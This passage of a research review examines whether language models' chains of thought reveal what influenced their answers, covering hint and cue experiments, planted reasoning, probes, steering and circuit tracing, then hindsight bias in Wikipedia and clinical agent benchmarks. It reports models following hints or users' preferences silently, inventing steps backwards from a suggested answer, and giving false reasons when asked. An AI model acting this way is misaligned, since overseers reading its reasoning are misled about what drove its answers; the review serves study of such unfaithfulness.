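Gema and colleagues tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Inkling, a 2026 model from Thinking Machines Lab. Their cues revealed a person's preferences instead of an answer. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals the person's politics. The cue appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, as a summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. A chain of thought counted as disclosing the cue's influence only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the person's preference.

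Every model disclosed this less often when the same text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also followed the cue without saying so more often when it came from a tool, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. They also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

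This is discouraging for leaked answers, because agents often encounter them in search results or files. But models might treat an answer differently from a preference, and Gema and colleagues did not test that.

Some of the silent cases may also be coincidences. Answers matched the cued side 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Each scenario had cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and took a side would match about half of them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without a cue.

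### Invented steps and denied influence

A chain of thought can omit a hint and still contain only sound steps. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes an algebra problem that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong without help. Given a hint toward the correct option, the model wrote a coherent derivation of that option and never mentioned the hint. Someone reading only the derivation would have no reason to suspect that the model had been given a hint.

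In other cases, the model invents the steps. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model produced an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had found that value by working backwards from the hint. A reader who didn't know about the hint could still catch this error by checking the calculation, but checking the steps of the algebra solution would not reveal that it left out the hint.

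Denial is different again, because someone has to ask the model what influenced its answer. The nearest evidence comes from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers planted text in the model's chain of thought instead of its prompt. In one case, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a sentence saying that the model should avoid Einstein. The stated reason was either a hatred of humans or that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

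The test used 50 questions, each with one item that models nearly always listed. Without the planted text, the item appeared in more than 99% of answers. With the planted text, it appeared in 7% to 44%, depending on the model and the reason given.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, Qwen3-8B gave it in 1.0% of its replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. In other replies, the models offered explanations such as wanting to represent different fields. The same three models gave the milder reasons in 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% of replies, respectively.

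The denominator for these disclosure rates may also be too large. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up replies, the same as the total number of runs with planted text, so the replies seem to include runs in which the model had listed the item. DeepSeek-R1 listed it in 43.6% of runs with the milder reasons. If all its disclosures came from the other 56.4%, its rate among actual omissions would be about 63% instead of 35%. The same correction would raise its rate for the hatred reason only from 5% to 7%, so disclosure of extreme reasons is very low either way.

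The replies were false explanations but not outright denials, since the question never mentioned the planted text. The results also may not apply to hints in a prompt. When Hao and colleagues put the same instruction in the user's message in a smaller comparison, the model attributed the omission to the user's request.

### Whether silence makes reasoning unfaithful

Barez and colleagues interpret the hint results as evidence that chains of thought are often post-hoc rationalizations. They consider an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. A faithful explanation can omit some internal computations but not a hint that decided the answer, and they call chains that omit such a hint "actively misleading".

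They also found that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought relied on the chain as an account of the model's actual computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. If those chains omit important influences, the papers' conclusions may not hold.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, published in December 2025, responds to this view, including as it appeared in an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper. It argues that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A chain of thought is a short summary of a very large computation, so it has to leave things out, but the reasons it states may still have contributed to the answer.

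The reply first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer key in metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed the hint did not mention it. The reply then tested these chains further.

#### Removing or forgetting the reasoning

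One test replaces the whole chain with three dots and asks the model for its answer again. If the answer changes, the chain contributed to the original answer and counts as faithful under this test. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that didn't mention the hint passed, and 60% passed for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-square hint.

Another test adjusts the model's weights to make it forget one step of the chain. The model then answers without any chain, and if its answer changes, the whole chain passes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that the researchers could test passed.

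The second test is lenient, because a single step is enough for a long chain to pass. It also applies only when the model gives the hinted answer both with and without a chain. In those cases, the model did not need to write out the reasoning to reach its answer, though it may have relied on some of the same knowledge.

Angdembay and colleagues raise a broader doubt about tests that remove text. They compared a related score, which measures how much the probability of an answer changes when individual steps are removed, with the expert labels collected by Shen and colleagues. When one chain was faithful and the other unfaithful, the faithful one scored higher only about 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

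They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can often recover the answer when a step is missing, but that a rationalization depends more on its exact text. The experts' labels are imperfect because they also come from reading the chains. But Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in chains that depended on hints, where they could tell the two kinds apart by experiment. An answer can therefore depend heavily on a chain because the model needed the chain to justify a hint.

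#### Sampling more chains

If models omit hints only because their explanations are incomplete, the reply argues, some other attempts should mention them. It sampled 128 chains for each question and kept those that followed the hint. It then estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. If c of n chains do so, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. For gemma-3-4b with the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 chains. The other two small models stayed below 50%. With the other hints, drawing more chains made little difference.

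The reply takes this pattern as evidence of incompleteness. But the chance of finding at least one mention rises with the number of chains whatever the reason for the silence. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%,

although 87% of the chains are silent. If each chain has only a 0.1% chance, the result is still below 2%, so a low starting rate could explain the flat results for the other hints. Sampling more chains also does not give any one chain more room, and a user normally sees only one.

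The judge model that looked for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it flagged actually acknowledged the hint, and it found only 31% of all the chains that did. The researchers repeated the removal and forgetting tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. That check does not cover the sampling result, where a few false alarms could add up over 16 chains.

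#### Separating the hint from the chain

The reply's best evidence comes from combining the prompt from one run with the chain from another. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, the old chain be the one the model wrote without the hint, and the new chain be the one it wrote with the hint. Then

direct effect = p(hint, old chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new chain) − p(no hint, old chain).

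Suppose p is 10% with no hint and the old chain. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises p to 35%, a direct effect of 25 percentage points. Replacing the chain without adding the hint raises p to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains did not mention the hint.

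The experiment therefore shows that these chains helped to produce the answer, which is evidence against dismissing every silent chain as irrelevant. But a rationalization can also have an indirect effect. The one-sided theatre passage would probably raise the forecast of a model that knew nothing about the sell-out, because it gives reasons to expect one. So the experiment does not show whether the model wrote the chain to reach an answer it had already accepted.

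Barez and colleagues respond in one sentence, acknowledging the reply's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but saying that any notable amount remains a dangerous risk. This is a good reason not to rely on a chain of thought to reveal what influenced an answer, and the reply itself accepts the hint test as a measure of such reporting. But it doesn't justify treating the share of chains that don't mention the hint as the share that are rationalizations.

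The disagreement is smallest for the metadata hint, which most closely resembles a leaked answer key. With this hint, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect, and according to the reply, revealing the answer this way encourages post-hoc rationalization. Nearly all the silent chains from the reply's two larger models also failed the three-dots test with this hint, except those from Qwen-3-32B on one set of questions.

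## Tracing a known answer through the model's reasoning

To find which part of a chain of thought pushes a model toward a hinted answer, and when the model settled on that answer, researchers restart the text partway through or examine the numbers that the model computes as it writes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* swapped whole chains between prompts, which does not show either of these things.

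### Restarting the reasoning partway

A hint might cause one bad step, such as a false claim that the rest of the chain of thought depends on. It might also slightly bias many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check a conclusion. *Thought Branches* distinguishes between these possibilities by moving part of a chain into a prompt without the hint.

Suppose a model sees a hint toward option B, writes 30 sentences and answers B. The experimenter copies the first sentence into a prompt that contains the question but no hint, lets the model continue from there 100 times, and counts how often it answers B. The experimenter repeats this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. If a single step decides the answer, the share of B answers should jump when the copied text first includes that step. But if that step is plainly illogical, the model may correct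 it once the hint is gone, and the share should stay low. If the bias builds up over many steps, the share should rise gradually.

The researchers ran this test on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, using multiple-choice questions with a professor's hint toward a wrong option. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each one, they hand-picked a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. An earlier post by the team, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives an illustration in which the first 8 of 30 sentences raise the share from 10% to 30%.

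Small biases at each step can add up to a large effect. Suppose a chain has ten points where the model can mention something for or against B. If it favours B half the time, at least six points will favour B in 38% of chains. If a hint raises the chance at each point to 60%, the share rises to 63%, even though each sentence may look normal.

Hints also seem to weaken self-correction. The word "Wait", which often introduces a recheck of a step, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. The researchers tested whether this accounted for the whole effect of a hint and found no evidence that it did. In informal tests, they asked other models to find the flaw in hinted chains. Even leading models of the time often accepted the reasoning, although they could easily answer the same questions on their own.

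A gradual rise doesn't by itself show that the hint is responsible, because support for B probably builds up in any chain that ends in B, even one written without a hint. The post's more direct evidence is that the sentences that most raised the probability of the hinted answer also tended to be those the hint had made more likely. It would be useful to compare these results with the effect of copying sentences from unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answers.

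*Thought Branches* calls the pattern "nudged reasoning" and describes it as more a real but biased reasoning process than a post-hoc rationalization. It supports this partly by noting that hints fail to change a model's answer more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that models don't adopt every answer they see, but weaker evidence about the cases where a hint does change the answer, and the experiment includes only those cases.

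### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

A model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts something from those numbers, such as the answer the model will eventually give.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used probes to test whether models settle on an answer before they write a chain. The prompts contained no hints, so any early answer came from the model's own processing of the question. Five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the chain. They averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", then took the difference:

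w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question, the probe scores how closely the activations point in the direction w. The AUC measures how well these scores predict the model's answer. It is the chance that a question the model will answer "yes" gets a higher score than one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table compares the AUC with how much a chain of thought helped the largest Gemma model.

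| Task | AUC across the five models | Gemma 2 9B accuracy without a chain | With a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probes did best on tasks where a chain of thought added little to accuracy and worst on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B needed one most. This fits the idea that models work out easy answers immediately and harder ones partly in the text they write. The probes may detect general concepts rather than answers. When the researchers translated the direction w back into words, they often found such concepts, for example "impossible" for anachronisms.

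### Changing the answer by steering

A probe can predict an answer from information that the model never uses, so the researchers tested for a causal effect. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered its activations toward the wrong answer by adding a multiple of w at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they steered equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

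Steering along w changed more answers than the random pushes did for every model and task. Strong random pushes also changed many answers, generally levelling off near 50%, the rate expected from a model that can no longer follow the question and guesses between two options. The gap was widest for the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

The researchers then had GPT-5-mini classify reasoning chains in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In a sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation (false premises that support the answer) and 40 as non-entailment (true premises that don't support it). Another 108 had both faults, and 5 had neither. Chains with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger and the text became less coherent. When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 chains again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label.

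One confabulated chain was about a golf tournament in which Mel had finished above Ada. The steered model wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have come first. In an example of non-entailment, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

Confabulation looks like reasoning built to fit an answer, but steering may also have changed how the model represented the facts, in which case the chain would accurately reflect that distorted representation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* cites non-entailment as evidence that the answer can change without support from the text. However, the researchers were still steering when the model wrote its final answer, so they may only have made the word "yes" or "no" more likely. They suggest stopping the steering just before the final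 answer to separate the two effects.

Results for reasoning models are mixed. In GPT-OSS 20B, the probe did well only on anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than random pushes. By contrast, in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a reasoning model had written anything, whether it would call a tool. Steering reversed that decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. Whether to use a tool may be easier to settle in advance than the answer to a logic puzzle.

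### Why an early answer doesn't make later text idle

The steering study's data are good evidence that the rest of the chain can still affect the model's answer after a probe can read that answer. The researchers also replaced chains that had led to correct answers, either with three dots or with a slightly edited version that pointed to the opposite answer.

For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the probe's AUC rounded to 1.000. Replacing the model's chain with dots changed 6% of its answers, while replacing it with a misleading chain changed 78%. The model did not need its chain, but the chain could still change its early answer. Gemma 2 9B did need its chain on the sports questions. The probe predicted its answers well (AUC 0.956), but replacing the chain with dots changed 52% of them.

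On logical deduction, by contrast, the dots changed none of the 50 answers tested for Qwen 2.5 3B, although the probe's AUC was only 0.690. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* treats answers that the dots leave unchanged as evidence that the model had chosen them before writing the chain. But a model can also work out an answer when the prompt asks for it.

Another problem is that a probe may be detecting the model's next word instead of a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They examined its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate, at points where it had not yet named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 23.4% by chance. Another predicted the model's final answer with 22.1% accuracy, close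 to the 18.6% chance level. Accuracy on the final answer rose only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion, reaching 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

But with a different model, different questions and a more powerful probe, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. So the earlier result isn't a general rule, but it is a reason to check what a probe has detected. Probes applied before the chain begins are probably less vulnerable to the problem, since the model is usually not about to name an answer at that point.

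Even a real early signal may not match the answer the model would give if stopped at that point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once it answers correctly when asked directly and keeps doing so at every later point. In the paper's arithmetic tests, probes could read information about carried digits throughout the chain, but the model's own answer usually became reliably correct only near the end.

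How much the later text matters also depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to track the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as they reasoned. They probed the activations, cut the chain short and made the model answer, and had another model judge from the text alone whether the chain had reached an answer. On relatively easy MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers often revealed the final answer long before the text did. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together.

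Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy, so much of the text on easy questions was not needed to reach the right answer. But Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe's reading changed sharply, though not reliably at the moment of the change. Checking an early answer can also be useful even if it rarely changes that answer.

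### Working backwards from a hint

Circuit tracing tries to reveal the calculation that connects an answer to the text, while probes can detect the answer but not that calculation. It breaks a model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular concepts such as the number 5, and maps how they strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces the next token.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on the trigonometry problem that Barez and colleagues cite. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot calculate that cosine directly. The user suggested an answer of 4, claiming to have worked it out by hand, but Anthropic's summary says this was wrong. The model divided the user's 4 by the 5 from the multiplication step and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

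Two checks support this account. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, the model consistently wrote a chain of reasoning that ended at the new number. When they gave it a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root and reached the right answer whatever the hint suggested. On the cosine problem without a hint, it claimed to use a calculator it didn't have and seemed to guess the answer.

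This is stronger evidence of rationalization than a chain that merely omits a hint, because it shows the step where the desired answer determined the reasoning. Barez and colleagues say such chains fail three of their criteria for a faithful explanation: the stated steps should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on them, and the explanation should include every important cause. The invented cosine also fails a fourth criterion, that the reasoning should be sound.

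The evidence comes from a few prompts on one older model, and the researchers selected examples where their method worked. Their method also could not show why the model used the hint at all. But the case suggests that a hint can act in ways other than gradual nudging. One invented number can determine the result of a short calculation, while an argument about a factual question has many places where smaller biases can enter.

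### Detecting rationalization from activations

A probe of a model's activations might detect rationalizations that look sound to a reader. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this on three small models with hinted multiple-choice questions, excluding reasoning that mentioned the hint. Before a model had written anything, their probes predicted with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82 whether it would switch to the hinted option.

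When the model's answer matched the hint, the probes also had to distinguish cases where the hint had changed the answer from cases where the model would have chosen that option anyway. Probes applied before the chain of thought did this about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain, and probes applied at the end of the chain did better.

The researchers also tried to read which option the hint had favoured. In one example with Qwen-3-8B, accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, fell close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The model may have returned to the hint when it was time to answer, but the rise doesn't establish this, because the hinted option was also readable at the end of chains that had not followed the hint. The hint could still have mattered in the middle of the chain, where the option was hard to read, because the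 model could still draw on the prompt.

A detector also has to work on cases unlike those it learned from. Angdembay and colleagues tested this with three kinds of chain for mathematics problems, all ending in correct answers:

- Genuine chains came from problems that the model solved without help.
- For instructed chains, the researchers gave the model the correct answer and told it to justify it.
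- Hint-induced chains came from problems that the model first got wrong. The researchers asked again, with a user suggesting the correct answer, and kept chains that switched to it without mentioning the suggestion.

They removed the instructions and hints before applying the probes, so that a probe could not simply detect the different prompts. The probes could distinguish instructed chains from genuine ones in all seven models tested. The researchers then applied probes trained on these chains to the chains that experts had labelled for Shen and colleagues. They treated right and wrong answers separately, as the two regimes in the paper's title.

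The table gives the AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over its layers.

| Training examples | Expert-labelled wrong answers | Expert-labelled right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed chains | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Hint-induced chains | 0.616 | 0.555 |

Only the 0.616 result was significantly better than chance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, neither kind of mathematics chain produced a probe that transferred reliably. When the researchers built hint-induced chains from logic questions instead, the probes transferred to wrong answers for Qwen but not for Llama. Probes trained directly on the experts' labels for wrong answers did not work on right answers, and those trained on the labels for right answers did not work on wrong ones.

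The failure of the instructed chains matters because they are the easiest to produce in large numbers. A detector can separate them from genuine reasoning and still miss unfaithful reasoning that nobody asked for. It may have learned to recognize only the internal activity of a model that has been told to justify an answer.

Some of the apparent switches in the hint-induced chains may have been luck, because the models solved 59% of those problems when the researchers posed them once more without a hint. The genuine and hint-induced chains also came from different problems, and a probe given only the question could partly tell them apart. But that probe did not transfer to the expert-labelled chains, so the difficulty of the problems probably doesn't explain the 0.616 result.

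It is still unclear why chains with correct answers help identify unfaithful chains with wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning in both groups may not have produced the answer that the model would have reached on its own. They have no direct evidence of this for the expert-labelled chains.

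## Audits of records written after the answer was known

Deleting the answer from a prompt does not remove its influence if the author of the remaining text knew the answer when writing. That author chose which earlier facts to include, and those facts can point to the answer even if the text never states it.

Wikipedia is a good place to look for this effect because it keeps every earlier version of an article. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) reports a study of German Wikipedia articles about 33 events. Von der Beck, Aileen Oeberst and other colleagues compared the last version from before each event, the first version that reported it, and the version from eight weeks later. Ten raters who did not know the research question judged how strongly each version suggested that a particular event was likely to happen.

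The ratings did not change significantly for elections, sports events, scientific discoveries or decisions. For disasters they rose, but only in the version from eight weeks later. Raters could already learn what had happened from the first reports of a disaster, and those reports did not raise the ratings. The increase therefore seems to have come from the explanations that editors added over the following weeks rather than from the raters' own hindsight bias, although the evidence covers only six disasters. Phrases such as "it was not surprising" were rare both before and after the events.

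The Wikipedia article on the Fukushima nuclear plant shows how an account can change without any such phrase. The version from eight weeks after the 2011 accident suggested a disaster mainly because it added facts that were already known before the accident, such as the risks of that type of reactor. A one-sided selection of facts is harder to catch because each sentence can still be verifiable and neutrally worded, as Wikipedia requires.

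Historians face the same difficulty. In their chapter *Hätte die Geschichte auch anders verlaufen können?* ("Could history have gone differently?"), von der Beck, Oeberst and colleagues write that historians may leave out evidence that pointed to another outcome, or consider it irrelevant. They quote the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." They also cite the debate over whether Hitler planned the murder of the Jews from the start. Historians who think he did read his early radical statements in light of what followed, while others argue that the plan emerged as the regime grew more extreme.

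Real events also reveal new information, so an article may change for good reasons. Von der Beck and her colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people received the same 11 invented newspaper cuttings about a dam in the Pyrenees. Some people also read that the dam had collapsed. Everyone then wrote a Wikipedia-style article, alone or in a group of three. On a five-point scale of how strongly the articles suggested a disaster, those by writers who knew of the collapse averaged 2.49 and the others 1.92. Working in a group made no difference. But writers who knew of the collapse could mention it, and that alone may have raised the ratings.

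Such articles can also affect readers. In a study of 446 people from six countries, those who read the later Fukushima article rated the accident 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale than those who read the earlier one. A smaller follow-up found the effect among American but not Vietnamese participants. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because the later article described real risks that the earlier one omitted.

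### Hindsight in medical test cases

Hospital discharge summaries raise the same problem. Physicians write them after reaching a diagnosis, and developers use them to build tests for diagnostic agents. In these tests, an agent reads a short description of a patient, orders examinations and names a diagnosis. If it orders an examination that the real patient never had, a second model, called a simulator, makes up a result. Developers often show the simulator the final diagnosis.

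In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) audited clinical agent benchmarks with a method called HINDAUDIT. They separated three channels through which hindsight could reach an agent: the diagnosis given to the simulator, the patient history given to the simulator, and the case description that the agent reads. Unlike experiments that show models a patient's full timeline, they looked for hindsight in the test materials. Hindsight in these materials also differs from lookahead bias, because a description can reveal the answer even to a model that remembers nothing about the patient.

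The data came from 27,489 emergency admissions at one US medical centre, in 50 common diagnostic categories. For 1,053 of them, Zhu and colleagues compared how well models diagnosed the same patient from different texts:

- The arrival-time text gave the patient's sex, the emergency department's first record (main complaint, vital signs, pain and urgency) and earlier medical history.
- The benchmark-style summary was a model's account of the patient before hospital, based on the discharge record. A filter had removed summaries that gave away the diagnosis.
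- The discharge history was the part of the discharge summary that comes before the physical examination.

Four models, Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5, chose among the 50 categories. All four are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The table shows how often their first choice was correct and the results of three further tests.

| Test | Arrival-time text | Benchmark-style summary | Discharge history |
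|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 25.4% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| Same models, diagnosis names deleted | 21.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| Same models, 1,091 other patients | 25.0% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Six agents that could order examinations | 30.7% | 37.9% | 43.2% |

The summaries raised the four models' accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and the discharge histories raised it by about 20. Zhu and colleagues first found this in an exploratory analysis. They then set criteria for a replication, including a minimum gap of 5 points, and the results from the other patients met them. In a further check, rewriting the arrival-time text in the style of the summaries added only 1.5 points, so style explains little of the gap.

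The six agents received real results for the examinations they ordered, which reduced the advantage of the later texts but didn't remove it. Their ranking hardly changed from one text to another. A benchmark built from discharge records may therefore exaggerate how well agents would diagnose newly arrived patients but still rank them roughly correctly.

### Why deleting the diagnosis left the gap unchanged

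Developers usually check that a case description does not name the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues applied a published filter of this kind, which rejected 34.6% of the summaries, but nearly half of those that passed still contained a word from the diagnosis. Deleting such words from all the texts lowered the models' accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The drop was about equal for each kind of text, so the accuracy gap between them remained.

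A reader can identify a disease from symptoms even when the text doesn't name it. Zhu and colleagues give an invented example of a 68-year-old woman who arrives complaining of weakness. The text from her arrival lists a fast pulse, low blood pressure, and a history of hypertension and arthritis. A summary written after her discharge adds two days of black, tarry stools, dizziness on standing, and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. The summary never mentions bleeding, but these details strongly suggest bleeding in the digestive tract.

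Many of the most informative words in the real summaries were of this kind. To test how much particular words mattered, Zhu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the summaries. It chose the right category in 49.1% of cases, and in 35.7% when given only the main complaint. Deleting the diagnosis names and words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and medical history from the summaries did not reduce its accuracy.

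Replacing the names with a placeholder raised the classifier's accuracy to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the placeholders showed how often and where the text had named the diagnosis.

But hindsight may not explain why a revealing symptom appears in a summary. The woman in the example may have told the first physician she met about the black stools. Or she may have mentioned them among a dozen other complaints, and whoever wrote the summary kept them because they fitted the diagnosis. The database has no notes, written at the time, of what patients told emergency physicians, so the arrival-time text lacks information that a physician could have obtained by asking. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

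The true effect could be much smaller. Given only the patient's sex and main complaint, the models were right 25.2% of the time, and adding vital signs and earlier medical history barely improved their accuracy. Most of the useful extra information was probably in the account of the current illness. Finding out how much of that account the physician already had would require notes written when the patient arrived.

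Differences between diseases don't settle the matter either. The summaries helped most with conditions that physicians usually confirm by imaging or a procedure, such as intestinal obstruction (a gain of 48 points), and did not help with headache. The summaries' writers may have used the later results to decide which details mattered, but patients with an obstructed intestine may also describe distinctive symptoms from the start. The gap also depends on the prompt. Different wording reduced one model's gap from 15 to 10 points for the summaries and from 21 to 7 for the discharge histories.

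### Simulators that knew the diagnosis

Giving simulators the diagnosis had much less effect. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on real laboratory results, then used them to predict the diagnosis from simulated results. If a simulator leaked the diagnosis into its results, the classifiers should have been more accurate when the simulator had been given it. Across five simulators, giving them the diagnosis improved accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

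One reason is that the simulators usually also had the discharge history, which already revealed much of the answer. A classifier that read only this history identified the diagnosis in 55.9% of cases, compared with 40.0% for one that read all the real examination results, so adding the diagnosis gave the simulator little new information. The history itself had a small effect. Simulated results pointed to the diagnosis slightly more strongly when the simulator had the history and diagnosis than when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint.

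The simulators also produced less informative results than real laboratories did. Zhu and colleagues measure this by the share of the diagnostic signal that a simulator keeps,

(p_sim − c) / (p_real − c),

where p_sim and p_real are the average probabilities that a classifier gives the true diagnosis from simulated and real results, and c is the 2% expected from guessing among 50 categories. In eight categories that physicians usually diagnose from laboratory tests, one simulator's results gave an average of 11.0% and the real results 26.4%. The simulator therefore kept (11.0 − 2) / (26.4 − 2), or about 37%, of the signal.

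Across all categories, general-purpose models prompted to act as simulators kept 16% to 62%, depending on the model and the classifier. Models trained on real records kept 70% to 84%. Knowing a diagnosis may not be enough to reproduce how a disease affects dozens of measurements at once.

Less informative results can still help an agent. In the same eight categories, an agent's top five diagnoses included the right one more often when the simulator had the full record, by 9.1 percentage points over a simulator that had only the sex and complaint and by 8.0 over the patients' real results. The analysis was exploratory and covered 175 cases, but there is a plausible explanation. Real patients sometimes have normal results on tests that their disease usually makes abnormal. With the full record, the simulator replaced 61% of these normal results with the typical abnormal ones, compared with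 39% when it had only the sex and complaint. An agent that relies on a few familiar signs would find the simulated patients easier to diagnose.

The audit covered only laboratory tests. Imaging and pathology reports are free text, so a simulator with access to the diagnosis can reveal it indirectly in more ways.

### Choosing evidence before seeing the results

A written case also spares the agent much of the work of deciding what to ask. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured how much this matters by having models gather the evidence themselves. In the foresight condition, GPT-5.5 began with limited information about a patient and requested more, one item at a time. In the hindsight condition, it saw the completed case without the diagnosis and listed the most useful facts in order of importance. A fresh session then made a diagnosis from those facts alone.

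After three requests in the foresight condition, the model was right in 33.1% of 181 cases. With the three facts it had picked in hindsight, it was right in 73.5%. The gap was smaller when the limit was twelve, with the model right in 52.5% of cases after twelve requests and 77.3% with twelve facts.

Ling uses "hindsight" to mean knowing the results, not the diagnosis. The difference may be small in practice, because the main analysis included only cases that the model could diagnose from complete information. The model had probably worked out the diagnosis before it picked the facts, much like a physician writing a discharge summary. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a selection of true facts can convey most of a diagnosis without naming it.

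Part of the gap arose because many requests produced nothing new. Three requests yielded only 2.09 new facts on average. But when Ling limited the hindsight selection to the same number of facts in each case, it still led to the right diagnosis 63.0% of the time. Requests for information the case didn't contain don't fully explain the gap either. In a subset of 120 cases, the model's accuracy was 31.7% both when it asked freely and when it chose from a menu of available items with the results hidden.

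The model's accuracy depended more on which facts it obtained than on their order. In 64.6% of cases, the model made six requests without obtaining the fact it ranked first in hindsight. Putting the facts it had gathered into a better order raised an overall accuracy score by 9.3 points, and replacing them with the facts selected in hindsight raised it by another 26.7 points.

The hindsight selection used results that nobody has when ordering a test, so the gap does not measure how much better the model could have done. A scan can be the right choice and still come back normal, and counting it as a mistake for that reason would be outcome bias. Ling therefore treats the hindsight condition as a reference point, not a strategy an agent could follow. However, about a quarter of the model's requests were plainly wasteful because they returned a fact it already had.

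## Trials of warnings, alternative outcomes and blinding

People who know an outcome can try to discount it, or they can rely on the judgement of someone who never learned it. Psychologists have tested both approaches since the 1970s, and researchers have recently begun testing similar ones on language models.

### Warnings and extra effort

In 1977, Fischhoff ran three experiments with about 320 people and found that hindsight bias extends to general knowledge. People who had just learned a fact overestimated how much they would have known without help. Telling them about the bias and urging them to work harder did not reduce it.

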